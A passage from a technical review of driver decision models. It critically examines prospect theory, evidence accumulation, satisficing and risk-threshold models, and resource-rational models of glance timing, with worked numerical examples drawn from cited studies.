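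This is weak evidence for loss aversion because the search started near a loss weight of 4. The other parameters also averaged close to their starting values. For instance, the crash weight began at 100,000 and averaged 97,077, and the time horizon began at 5 s and averaged 5.09 s. The starting values may have been good guesses, but the recordings may also have contained too little information to move them. Individual loss weights ranged from 0.2 to 9.9 across the two recordings, so the average describes few drivers well.

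As a validation test, the researchers used the most common parameter values from each recording to predict the other. The average error was about 0.3, roughly twice the 0.15 at which the fitting procedure could stop. By their figures, differences between drivers account for about three-quarters of the squared error.

The model allows crashes, so the researchers could also study which parameters produced them in simulated traffic. One simulation, in which reaction times averaged 2 s and varied widely between drivers, produced 249 crashes. There were none when the crash weight, which sets how much drivers care about crashing, was cut from 100,000 to 0.5 for every driver.

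### Merging into a roundabout

*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) applies cumulative prospect theory to a driver entering a roundabout, who can either merge ahead of a car already on it or wait for that car to pass. Waiting has a predictable outcome, while merging ahead works out well only if the other car yields.

The researchers estimated the model in three steps. They first inferred the utility of a trajectory from recorded driving, as a weighted sum of features for speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the distance between the cars. They then set the probability that the other car yields with a fixed formula,

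p = 1 / (1 + exp(TTC₁ − TTC₂)),

where TTC₁ and TTC₂ are the times that the merging car and the other car need to reach the crossing point at their present speeds. If the merging car would arrive 1 s earlier, p is 73 per cent. Lastly, they estimated the curvature of the value function and the shape of the weighting function from the drivers' choices in 67 pairs of vehicles.

The fitted curvature exponent was 0.98, so the value function was almost a straight line. The reference point was zero and every outcome counted as a gain, so loss aversion played no role. The only substantial part of prospect theory that remained was probability weighting, with a fitted parameter of 0.67. That value gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.17 and a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.76, close to the pattern in money gambles.

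The resemblance is hard to interpret because the researchers never measured how likely drivers thought the other car was to yield. If their formula makes this probability change too steeply with the difference in arrival times, a weighting function that flattens the change will improve the fit even if drivers do not distort probabilities. The published equation for merging also seems to contain an error, because it multiplies the utility of merging when the other car does not yield by the weight of the probability that it does. If the computation contained the same error, the fitted parameter does not describe how drivers weight the probability of yielding.

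The model predicted 95.45 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82 per cent for a rule that used only the two arrival times and had no fitted parameters. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct answers out of 22, so the difference may come from only three decisions. A neural network predicted 65 per cent correctly on pairs of vehicles that it had not seen. It reached 97 per cent when the researchers shuffled all the one-second excerpts, so that parts of the same merge could appear in both training and testing.

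### Would a plain utility model do as well?

Neither the car-following study nor the roundabout study compared its model with expected utility, although this would have been easy. Setting w_m and γ to 1 makes the car-following model's value function linear, and setting the exponent and the weighting parameter to 1 reduces the roundabout model to ordinary expected utility. The roundabout result shows that a model with utilities can predict better than arrival times alone, but not whether the weighting function contributed to the improvement.

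Overweighting the probability of a crash can have the same effect on a driver's choices as assigning a larger loss to it. In the overtaking example, a driver who weights probabilities accurately also decides not to overtake if the loss from a crash exceeds about 20,000 units. When every crash has a probability of 0.001, multiplying its weight by 8.4 has the same effect as multiplying its loss by 8.4. The two explanations can predict different choices only when the crash probability varies. At a probability of 0.1, the weighting function multiplies the weight by only 1.7, while the larger loss is still multiplied by 8.4. An experiment to separate them would therefore have to vary the crash probability over a wide range, and naturalistic data rarely include a measured crash probability.

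A further difficulty is the choice of reference point. Suppose the chance of a crash in the overtaking example is 1 in 5,000 and the other numbers are unchanged. A driver who takes the present journey as the reference point sees the 20 units as a gain. Overtaking is worth about 13.8 − 20.8 = −7, so this driver stays. A driver who is late and takes the planned arrival time as the reference point sees staying as a certain loss of 20 units, worth −31.4. Overtaking avoids that loss and leaves only the crash risk, worth −20.8, so this driver overtakes.

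Lateness may well affect drivers in this way, and the theory has the advantage of predicting it. However, a modeller who chooses the reference point after seeing the behaviour can explain either decision. The car-following model uses the present speed as its reference point, and the roundabout model uses a utility of zero, but neither study measured what the drivers treated as normal. Tversky and Kahneman note that no formal theory explains how people frame a choice, which includes setting the reference point.

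Parameters from money gambles may not carry over to driving either. People in those experiments knew the amounts and probabilities, and no one could get hurt. A modeller also has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a crash, and this decision can matter more than the shape of the value function. If the crash in the original example counted as a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10,000, the 1992 parameters would give +5 instead of −49, and the driver would go. Some models avoid this trade-off by letting the driver accept any option whose risk stays below a limit, while the takeover model includes a penalty for looming in the driver's reward.

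Prospect theory also does not model how long a decision takes. A value of −49 implies that the driver stays, but not whether the decision takes half a second or five seconds. Hamdar and Mahmassani had to add a separate reaction time, which averaged about 0.6 s in their fits. The roundabout model predicts the choice from each second of driving without representing how the driver reaches it.

### Letting value drive accumulation

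Evidence accumulation can supply the missing account of time if the difference in value between two options sets the drift:

dD = k (V_go − V_stay) dt + σ dW,

where k converts value into drift. Take the original overtaking driver, with boundaries at ±1, σ = 1 and an illustrative k of 0.02. The value of −49 gives a drift of −0.98, so the driver stays in 88 per cent of cases and decides after 0.77 s on average. The driver who treats the crash as impossible has a drift of +0.28, goes in 64 per cent of cases and takes 0.97 s. Value now affects both the choice and its timing.

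Laboratory choices unrelated to driving support this idea. *Neural correlates of evidence accumulation during value-based decisions revealed via simultaneous EEG-fMRI* reports an experiment in which 21 hungry people chose between snacks they had rated earlier. They chose faster and more consistently when the ratings were further apart. An accumulation model reproduced both effects, and its predicted build-up of evidence correlated with EEG voltage over the top and back of the head.

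Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving models of pedestrian crossing behavior using neural signatures of decision-making*, tested value-driven accumulation in a road-crossing task. Sixteen people watched a car approach on a screen from 40 m away, with a time-to-arrival of 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4 s. They pressed a key when they wanted to cross, before or after the car had passed, and heard a beep if it hit them. Each completed 256 trials while wearing scalp electrodes.

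The researchers compared two main sources of drift. In the perception-based model, the drift is α(TTA − θ), so it falls by the same amount with every second that the car comes closer. In the utility-based model, the pedestrian compares crossing now with waiting for the car to pass. Progress across the road brings a benefit at rate U, while crossing in front of the car brings a discomfort that grows as the car approaches. After the car has passed, both options bring the same benefit, so only the time until then matters:

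drift = ∫₀ᵀ tanh(U − c/s) ds.

T is the present time-to-arrival, s is the time left before the car arrives and c sets the pedestrian's concern about a collision. The tanh function keeps the net benefit at each moment between −1 and 1. With illustrative values of U = 1 and c = 1, the drift is:

| Time-to-arrival | Drift |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.79 |
| 3.5 s | 0.47 |
| 3 s | 0.18 |
| 2.5 s | −0.11 |
| 2 s | −0.36 |

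The pedestrian accumulates evidence for crossing while the car is more than about 2.7 s away, and for waiting once it is closer. The researchers have to fit this threshold in the perception-based model, but in the utility-based model it follows from the balance of benefit and discomfort.

Behavioural data alone hardly distinguished the two models. Each had seven parameters and a falling boundary, and the AIC was 22,445 for the utility-based model and 22,456 for the perception-based one. The 11-point difference, summed over 16 people, is less than the 14 points that the strictest guideline requires. The utility-based model's advantage came mainly from the slowest crossings at the longest time-to-arrival.

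The electrode recordings favoured the utility-based model more clearly. When people crossed before the car, the voltage at the key press was higher for times-to-arrival of 3.5 and 4 s than for 2.5 and 3 s. The accumulated evidence in the utility-based model fell into the same two groups, while in the perception-based model it rose step by step across all four conditions. During the last 400 ms before the key press, the voltage correlated more strongly with the utility-based model's evidence in every condition. A given amount of evidence corresponded to about the same voltage at every time-to-arrival only in the utility-based model.

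The correlations are weaker evidence than the differences between conditions, because any two quantities that rise steadily before a key press will correlate. It is also uncertain how directly the voltage records the running total. In the looming experiment by Markkula and colleagues, the voltage began to rise less than half a second before the response, however long people had been gathering evidence. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* reports that a build-up of this kind can also be an artefact of overlapping brain responses. Its re-analysis covered four earlier datasets, one from an experiment in which 21 people chose between snacks.

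The utility-based model is not a form of prospect theory, because it has no reference point, loss aversion or decision weights, and it treats collision risk as a growing discomfort rather than a probability. The comparison therefore supports accumulation based on the expected benefit of an action, but gives no reason to prefer a nonlinear treatment of risk over a plain utility. Ma and colleagues also point out that people could use a perceptual rule of thumb that approximates utility, in which case the two kinds of model would describe the same behaviour.

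Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the models again in a follow-up experiment with 25 people, who did a counting task in half of the trials. *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing* reports that utility-based versions again fitted better than perception-based ones. No version reproduced behaviour well at the shortest time-to-arrival, 2.5 s, without the counting task. People crossed in front of the car less often than any version predicted, and those who did cross started sooner. As a result, the best version predicted too many collisions in the most dangerous condition.

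## Satisficing and safety margins

Expected utility theory and prospect theory both assume that a driver compares the options and takes the one with the highest value. On a quiet motorway this would mean constant adjustment, because a slightly better speed or lane position nearly always exists. A satisficing driver accepts any state that is good enough and acts only when the current state is not.

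### Simon's aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon doubted that people can carry out the calculations that economic theory requires. He proposed that they use an aspiration level to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and look for an option that leads only to satisfactory outcomes. In one of his examples, a house seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may have to answer each offer before seeing the next, and so takes the first offer that reaches $15,000. In 1956 Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

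Satisficing can save a lot of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ sequences. When he looked only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two games he tried.

The aspiration level also adapts. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes a seller who may raise the acceptable price after many bids just below it, or lower it after a run of low bids. By the same logic, a driver stuck at a busy junction would come to accept gaps that seemed too short at first.

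### Comfort zones

Traffic psychologists have long disagreed about whether drivers aim for a particular level of risk. Gerald Wilde argued that they do, and that they correct whenever risk is above or below that level. In 1976 Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers act only when perceived risk exceeds a threshold. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, prefer the threshold theory because drivers with a target level of risk would always follow one reference path, such as the centre of the lane, and real drivers do not.

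Summala later extended the idea beyond risk in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts*. In his "multiple comfort model", drivers keep several things within a comfortable range: their safety margins in time and space, their progress, their compliance with rules, the car's behaviour on the road, and the pleasure of driving. A driver stuck behind a tractor is safe but outside the comfort zone for progress, so has a reason to overtake.

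Drivers can also stay with an option even when they know a better one. *Satisficing Revisited* (Goodrich, Stirling and Boer, 1999) describes a driver who follows a slower car for a long time on a nearly empty road, then suddenly realises that overtaking would be easy. Following was acceptable because its benefits outweighed its costs, so the driver did not have to look for an alternative.

Goodrich, Boer and Inoue (1998), in *Brake Initiation and Braking Dynamics*, turned this comparison into a braking rule. The driver carries on without braking as long as

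A ≥ bR.

A, the benefit of the present state, falls as the gap closes faster. The researchers estimated it as the share of non-braking moments in which inverse tau was higher than it is now. R, the cost, rises as the headway shortens, and is the share of braking onsets at which the headway was longer than it is now. The constant b weights the cost. With b = 0.53, a driver for whom A is 0.3 and R is 0.5 carries on, because the weighted cost is 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.27, which is less than A. If the headway shortens until R is 0.8, the weighted cost rises to 0.42 and the driver brakes.

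The data came from ten people in a simulator, who drove with cruise control at about 20 m/s while other cars cut in ahead of them. The rule sorted 87 per cent of the sampled moments correctly into braking and not braking, and 90 per cent with b = 0.20. These figures somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy, because the researchers estimated A, R and b from the same moments. The rule also locates only the edge of the comfort zone, and does not establish that drivers make no adjustments inside it.

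### A band or a peak

Consider two drivers who each follow a car at 25 m/s. One is content with any headway between 1.5 and 2.5 s, which means any gap from 37.5 to 62.5 m. The other has a utility that peaks at 2 s, or 50 m. Both start with a gap of 50 m, and the car ahead slows by 0.5 m/s. The first driver does nothing for 25 s, until the gap has shrunk to 37.5 m. The second starts to ease off at once. Over a long drive, their recordings should differ in several ways:

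| Pattern in the recording | Content from 1.5 to 2.5 s | Utility peaks at 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Headways | Spread across the band | Clustered around 2 s |
| Corrections | None inside the band, a clear one at its edge | Frequent, and larger further from 2 s |
| Headway after a car cuts in at 1 s | About 1.5 s | About 2 s |
| Headway after catching up from 4 s | About 2.5 s | About 2 s |

Limited perception can make these differences harder to detect. When a car 1.8 m wide is 50 m ahead and the gap closes at 0.5 m/s, the car's image expands at about 0.0004 rad/s, far below the 0.003 rad/s at which people watching for looming detect it. So even a driver who wanted a headway of exactly 2 s might do nothing for a while. Asking drivers to hold 2 s as precisely as they can would help test this explanation. If they stay much closer to 2 s than they normally do, failure to see the change doesn't alone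 explain their usual slack.

There is little direct evidence on headways. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, two professional drivers on a test track started 5 to 40 m behind another car and then moved to a natural following distance. One settled at 1.47 s on average and the other at 2.01 s, whatever the speeds of the two cars. This consistency suggests a preferred headway, though the second driver's could also come from accepting any headway within a band. That driver began nearly every trial closer than 2.01 s, and a driver who always starts too close would reliably stop dropping back at the band's lower edge.

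Lane keeping offers some support for a satisficing band. In a simulator study with 28 drivers, which Kolekar and colleagues cite, the car's position varied more in wider lanes. Drivers who aimed for the centre with the same precision in every lane would not show this pattern. But drivers who maximise utility could also show it, if they consider a given drift less dangerous in a wide lane and so put less effort into correcting it.

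### The driver risk field

Kolekar and colleagues built the risk threshold into a working model that steers and controls speed. It calculates perceived risk from two maps of the road ahead. One, the driver's risk field, represents the driver's belief about where the car might be in the next few seconds. The other assigns a penalty to each point on the road: 0 inside the driver's lane, 500 outside it and 2,500 where there is another car. The model multiplies the two maps point by point and adds up the products.

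The risk field follows the path that the car would take if the steering angle δ and the speed v stayed the same. At a distance s along this path, its height and width are

height = p (s − vt)², width = (m + k|δ|) s + c.

The look-ahead time t is 3.5 s in the fitted model, so at 20 m/s the field reaches 70 m ahead. With p = 0.0064, its height falls from 31 at the car to 8 at 35 m and 0 at 70 m. The width starts at c, a quarter of the car's width, and grows slowly with distance at rate m. It grows faster when the driver is steering, because larger movements are less precise. The constant k is zero on the inside of a bend and 1.38 on the outside, so the field spreads outwards and the modelled driver cuts the corner.

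A threshold on this risk creates a comfort zone. Suppose the lane is straight and 3.5 m wide, and the maps have one point per square metre. In the middle of the lane at 20 m/s, the risk is about 360. The driver reaches the fitted threshold of 3,000 after drifting about 0.45 m to one side, or about 0.32 m at 25 m/s. In a lane 2.5 m wide, the risk at 20 m/s is above 3,000 even in the middle, so the driver has to slow to about 15 m/s.

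When risk is below the threshold, the modelled driver moves towards a desired speed and keeps the car parallel to the road. When risk is above it, the model searches for a steering angle that would bring it back below. If there is one, the driver steers just enough to reach the threshold, rather than minimising risk, and keeps accelerating towards the desired speed. If steering is not enough, the driver takes the angle with the lowest risk and slows down. Kolekar and colleagues added the parallel steering because a driver who corrected only at the threshold would bounce from one side of the lane to the other.

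The researchers estimated the parameters from one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times after being told to drive faster. For the faster drives they kept the same risk field and costs, but the threshold rose from 3,000 to 5,200 and the desired speed from 21.6 to 26 m/s.

They then compared trends in the model's behaviour, not its exact trajectories, with published studies of seven situations: bends, lane widths, cars parked in the lane, cars parked beside it, car following, overtaking and oncoming traffic. Like the people in the studies, the modelled driver slows down for tighter bends and narrower lanes, moves away from parked cars and oncoming traffic, and brakes harder after approaching a car faster. Its headway, like people's, was almost the same behind cars travelling at 12.5 and 15 m/s, but it was longer than the average driver's.

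Covering seven situations with one model is an achievement, since most driver models cover only one. But some of the agreement follows directly from the design. For instance, without the widening with steering angle, the modelled driver would take every bend at the same speed. Most of the trends are also weak evidence for satisficing in particular, because a driver who balanced the same risk against lost time could slow down and move aside in the same places. Kolekar and colleagues did not test such a driver.

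Some of the model's failures come from satisficing. After overtaking, the modelled driver does not return fully to the original lane, because the overtaking lane has a very low cost and staying partly in it is good enough. At a junction the driver would speed up, because there is more open road and the model has no cost for traffic that is not yet visible. The researchers suggest adding costs for places such as junctions and red lights.

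In later work, the threshold determines when drivers reconsider their plans. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), drivers keep to a plan until perceived risk exceeds a personal limit, then make a new one. This connects satisficing to intermittent control, in which drivers adjust the steering wheel and pedals in separate steps.

### Good enough, sure enough and worth the effort

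An aspiration level and a decision boundary are both thresholds, the first on how good an option must be and the second on how sure the driver must be before deciding. Suppose that a driver waiting to turn left has an aspiration level of 6 s, the shortest gap they will accept. Raising it to 7 s makes the driver refuse a 6.5 s gap, however clearly visible it is. Raising the boundary instead makes the driver take longer to judge the gap and misjudge it less often, but a clearly visible gap of 6.5 s is still acceptable.

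Resource rationality differs again in assuming that the driver finds the best trade-off between the quality of a choice and the time and effort of making it. Suppose that gaps arrive one after another, with values to the driver spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, and that the driver loses 2 points by waiting for the next one. If the driver accepts gaps worth at least r, the next gap improves on r by (100 − r)²/200 points on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when this gain equals the 2-point loss, which gives r = 80. The best policy is therefore to take the first gap worth at least 80 points, as a satisficing driver with an aspiration level of 80 would.

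All three accounts predict the same behaviour if the aspiration level happens to be 80, the penalty for waiting stays at 2 points and each gap is so easy to judge that evidence reaches the boundary almost at once. In fog, judgements become slower and less accurate, so the boundary matters. If the penalty rises to 8 points, perhaps because cars are queueing behind, the best level drops to 60. A resource-rational driver who knows the new penalty switches to 60 at once, but a satisficing driver, who never calculates the penalty, keeps to 80 until experience lowers the level.

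Goodrich and colleagues object to merging satisficing with resource rationality. They argue that maximising a utility that accounts for the effort of thinking is still optimisation, and does not explain how the decision-maker arrived at that criterion.

The risk field and evidence accumulation make different predictions for emergencies. In the risk field model, the driver reacts as soon as risk passes the threshold, however quickly it rose. Momentary thresholds of this kind fitted braking times worse than accumulated looming did.

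### When a ride-hailing driver stops for the day

An aspiration level can also apply to a whole shift. Akula, Telukunta and Nadendla (2024), in *Driver Fatigue Prediction using Randomly Activated Neural Networks for Smart Ridesharing Platforms*, model drivers who stop work when their earnings reach a target that falls during the day. The driver stops after the first ride t for which

total earnings ≥ λβ^(t − 1),

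where λ is the target at the start of the day and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it falls. In their example, five rides are worth 6, 4, 2, 0 and 9 units. With a fixed target of 15, the driver needs all five. With β = 0.9, the target falls as the day goes on:

| Ride | Total earned | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.9 |

The driver stops after the fourth ride, which added nothing, because the target has dropped below 12. (Akula and colleagues say the driver stops after the third, which does not match their formula.) Their model is called dynamic discounted satisficing because λ and β also change from day to day, depending on the previous day's earnings and number of rides.

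The researchers tested the model on the fares of ten Chicago taxi drivers. In their results, they report an accuracy of 78 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for a model whose λ and β stay the same every day. In their conclusion, they report 35 per cent. The 78 and 35 per cent figures may differ because the model labels each ride as worked or not worked, so it can label most rides correctly and still get the last one wrong.

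Akula and colleagues interpret the falling target as fatigue, but the model predicts when drivers go home, not how well they drive. It does not include reaction times, lapses of attention or steering errors, so it does not describe how sleep loss affects driving. Drivers may also stop for reasons other than fatigue, such as collecting a child from school, or carry on while exhausted because they have rent to pay.

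### Can an aspiration level explain anything?

The main objection to satisficing is that a modeller who can set the aspiration level freely can fit almost any behaviour. If a driver follows at a headway of 1.4 s and later at 1.1 s, the modeller can widen or shift the band of acceptable headways to fit. Giarlotta and Petralia call Simon's basic procedures extremely general and note that they do not guarantee that a solution exists or is unique.

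Simon's adaptive level partly answers this, because it should rise after good experiences and fall after bad ones, and a driver whose level did the opposite would be evidence against the theory. The ride-hailing model loses this advantage because its daily update can give the previous day's earnings a positive or a negative weight, so it can fit a driver whose target falls after a good day as easily as one whose target rises. The researchers also didn't measure the target separately, but inferred it from the same decisions to stop that the model was meant to explain.

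It is safer to fix the threshold once and use it in new situations. Kolekar and colleagues applied the same two thresholds, one for normal and one for faster driving, to all seven situations. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (2024) instead limits the model's freedom by assuming that drivers perceive risk alike and differ only in how much of it they tolerate. However, matching a trend is a lenient test, since many thresholds would make a driver slow down in a narrow lane. The threshold of 3,000 also means little by itself, because doubling both it and every cost would not change the situations in which the driver crosses it.

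Independent measurement would be even more convincing. The shape of the risk field comes from an earlier experiment in which drivers rated the risk of obstacles and also steered around them. Researchers could collect similar ratings at the moment drivers start to correct their speed or position. Finding about the same ratings in bends, narrow lanes and car following would support a single threshold.

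Utility models are open to the same objection, since a modeller can place the peak at whatever headway the driver kept. But a band and a peak predict different behaviour wherever they lie. A satisficing driver should not correct changes in headway within the band, even visible ones, and should settle at a longer headway after catching up with a car than after being cut off by one.

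## Attention as a limited resource

A driver who accepts any position within a band still has to look at the road to know whether the car is inside it. The eyes take in detail from only a small part of the scene at a time, and every look at the road uses time that the driver could spend on the mirrors, a map or a phone.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give resource rationality a formal definition. Of all the strategies that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

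expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

Attention has an opportunity cost, because time and thought used for one decision are not available for the next. Suppose that a driver who wants to change lanes can glance at the mirror once, which takes 0.5 s and gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, or check twice, which takes 1.2 s and is right 99 per cent of the time. The driver loses 100 points for a mistake and 3 points for each second spent checking. The average loss is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 points for the single glance and 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 for the double check, so the double check is better. If the penalty rises to 10 points per second because the car ahead is slowing, the average losses are 10 and 13, and the single glance is better.

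Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found a good strategy for most decisions, so they do not assume that people do this arithmetic while driving. They present the principle as a method for turning assumptions about mental limits into precise models, and they consider it too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Driving with the view blocked

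Driving researchers treated attention as a limited resource long before the term existed. In *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*, Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967) assumed that drivers attend to the road only at intervals. Between looks, drivers become less certain about the car's position and possible obstacles, and they look again when their uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

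Senders and colleagues tested this on drivers whose view they interrupted. They measured how the amount of interruption related to speed, estimated the model's parameters for different drivers and roads, and judged the model a fair approximation of what drivers did. Improbable Research's *Driving while blinding self with helmet* (2010) shows a film of the experiment, in which a man drives down a major highway while a helmet repeatedly flaps shut over his eyes.

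*Attentional Demand as a Measure of the Influence of Visibility Conditions* describes another helmet experiment, in which six drivers chose when to look while driving a slalom course at a set speed of 30 or 45 mph. The helmet's shield stayed shut until they pressed a foot switch, which gave them a half-second view. They also wore goggles that dimmed the scene. The darker the goggles, the more often the drivers looked, and the effect was stronger at 45 mph. An uncertainty threshold can explain this, because a dimmer view leaves the driver less sure of the car's position and so closer to the threshold.

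### The best length for a glance

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, with a margin of 0.9 m on each side. While the driver looks away, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position grows as 0.25 m times the square root of the seconds since the last look. After 2 s it is 0.35 m, so the margin is about 2.5 standard deviations wide, and the chance that the car is over a lane edge is about 1 per cent. After 4 s the standard deviation is 0.5 m, and the chance is about 7 per cent.

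To find the best glance, the calculation also needs the value of looking away. Let a second task earn b points for each second of attention, and let the driver lose 100 points if the car is outside the lane at the end of a glance. Each look back takes 1 s, during which the driver brings the car back to the middle. If P(t) is the chance of being outside after t seconds, a driver who repeats glances of length t earns on average

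(bt − 100 P(t)) / (t + 1)

points per second. These are the glance lengths that maximise it:

| Situation | Uncertainty after 1 s | Margin | b | Best glance | Chance of being outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.25 m | 0.9 m | 1 | 1.2 s | 0.10% |
| Twice the speed | 0.35 m | 0.9 m | 1 | 0.56 s | 0.06% |
| Lane 0.4 m narrower | 0.25 m | 0.7 m | 1 | 0.68 s | 0.07% |
| Lane 0.4 m wider | 0.25 m | 1.1 m | 1 | 1.9 s | 0.13% |
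| Second task worth more | 0.25 m | 0.9 m | 3 | 1.6 s | 0.50% |

The row for twice the speed assumes that sideways error builds up with each metre travelled, so its variance grows twice as fast over time. Under this assumption, the driver shortens the glance by more than half. A driver who looks back at the road when uncertainty reaches a fixed threshold would also look back sooner at higher speed, but would not look away for longer when the second task became more valuable. The resource-rational calculation instead derives the threshold from what the driver stands to gain and lose.

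The square-root rule probably understates the danger of long glances. A car pointing half a degree off the lane's direction at 25 m/s drifts sideways at 0.22 m/s and uses up the whole margin in about 4 s, even with no other disturbance.

### Learning when to look

Later models kept the idea of growing uncertainty but relied on people to specify the other parts. In the well-known SEEV models, drivers look more often at sources of information that are conspicuous, valuable, quick to change and easy to reach, and experts set the values of these factors. Other models use fixed rules for when to switch between tasks. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta, 2020) presents a model that learns when to switch.

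Their model has three parts. The driving part steers and assigns a probability to each possible lane position. While the driver looks at the road, noisy observations sharpen this belief. While the driver looks away, the model can only predict the position from its steering and speed, so the belief spreads out. The driving part loses points whenever the car is outside the lane. The search part moves the eyes across items on a display in the car, loses points for the time it takes to read each one, and earns a large reward for finding the target. A supervisor gives visual attention to driving or searching based only on the other two parts' estimates of their future points.

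The expectations come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. After each action, the driving and search parts update the expected total Q for the situation they were in:

new Q = Q + α (r + γQ′ − Q).

Here r is the reward just received, Q′ is the expected total for the next situation and action, α sets the speed of learning, and γ discounts rewards further in the future. For example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, if a situation with a Q of −2 leads without penalty to one with a Q of −4, the first situation's Q becomes −2 + 0.1 × (0 − 3.6 + 2) = −2.16. The penalty for leaving the lane thus spreads backwards to the moments before it. The simulated driver comes to expect losses when its belief about the lane position is vague, and the supervisor learns to return attention to the road before the car leaves the lane.

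The researchers tested the model against 12 people, who drove in a simulator at a fixed speed of 60 or 120 km/h while searching for a three-letter code among six or nine on a display. The display was far enough below the road that they could not watch both. Apart from the steering noise, which the researchers set by hand so that the model drove reliably but not perfectly, the parameter values came from earlier research or from the task itself. None came from fitting the 12 drivers' data. The model's predictions compared with the drivers' behaviour as follows:

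| Measure | R² | Average error relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Time per search | 0.95 | 43% |
| Number of glances at the display | 0.93 | 31% |
| Variation in lane position | 0.88 | 35% |
| Length of glances at the display | 0.80 | 29% |
| Lane departures | 0.49 | not given |

R² is the share of the differences between conditions that a straight line through the model's predictions accounts for, so it can be high even when every prediction is far too low. The model predicted which conditions were harder much better than it predicted actual times. It searched faster than people did, partly because it left out their hesitation before reporting that the target was missing. It got the direction of the difference wrong in eight of 60 comparisons between conditions. Five of those eight concerned lane departures, which were rare and varied a lot between people.

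People's glances at the display were about 0.2 s longer with nine items than with six, and the model's glances also grew. Doubling the speed raised the variation in lane position by about 0.06 m but had no detectable effect on the length of people's glances. Under the calculation above, the driver would cut the glance by more than half. One possible reason for the difference is that these drivers were never close to leaving their lanes, which were 3.5 m wide. Their typical variation in lane position was well under 0.2 m. Another possible reason is that people tend to finish a piece of a task, such as reading an item, before they look up.

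### Bends, speed and lane centring

The 2020 model drove at constant speed on a gently curved road. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, added bends, pedals and a lane-centring system that steers the car towards the middle of its lane. Their simulated driver tracks its own uncertainty about where the car is. In each 0.1 s step without a view of the road, this changes to

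√(σ² + σ_p² + σ_t²),

where σ is the uncertainty so far, σ_p comes from noise in the car's movement and σ_t from the driver's imprecise sense of time. At a steady speed, this adds the same variance at each step, so uncertainty grows with the square root of time, as in the calculation above. The researchers trained the driving part with random interruptions of 0.2 to 5 s, so that it learned what a long glance away tends to cost. Moving the eyes to or from the display takes 0.2 s, during which neither task has the driver's attention.

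The model loses one point for each step off the road and also loses points for driving more than 10 km/h above or below the speed limit. The researchers multiplied the driving points by five before adding the search points, to balance safe driving against quick searching. They also adjusted the noise values using data from the same 12 drivers as in 2020. The typical error in glance length was then only 0.11 s, but this is less impressive than the untuned model's larger error because the researchers had tuned the model to this experiment.

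For a harder test, the researchers kept the tuned values and simulated driving at 30 to 150 km/h, with lane centring on and off. They compared the results with 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use recorded on real roads in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. In both the model and the data, glances at the screen were shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane centring.

The R² was 0.97, but the comparison used only six averages, one for each of three speed ranges with lane centring on and off. The typical error was 1.7, which is longer than a typical laboratory glance if the unit is seconds. The model's glances were too long with lane centring and too short without it. At low speed, the model assigned a slightly higher value to the automated steering alone than to steering with the driver's own noisy view of the road.

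The longer glances could have other explanations. In the real cars, adaptive cruise control also controlled speed, so the drivers had given up more than steering. Drivers may also switch on automation mostly on easy roads, where they would look away for longer anyway. The model also predicts shorter glances in bends, but the comparison with road data does not test this because it covers only speed and lane centring.

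*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) produces similar behaviour with an active inference model in which looking at the road has value because it reduces uncertainty. On an empty, straight road, the simulated driver looks back up once this value outweighs the preference for continuing the second task.

### What drivers take in while looking away

In glance models, drivers see nothing of the road while they look elsewhere. This is roughly true of exact lane position during a display task, but a looming car is large enough to notice in the corner of the eye. In test-track experiments, drivers who kept their eyes on a second task still braked for a car they were closing in on, but later than usual.

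Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2021), in *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances*, built this into an accumulation model of braking. The running total A grows as

dA/dt = Kε − M − CA + noise,

and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. K, M and C are the gain, offset and leak described earlier. The input ε is the difference between the inverse tau the driver sees and the inverse tau the driver expects, which is zero until the driver has started braking. During a glance away from the road, the model multiplies the looming input by a weight w. With w = 0 the driver is blind to looming, and with w = 1 looking away makes no difference.

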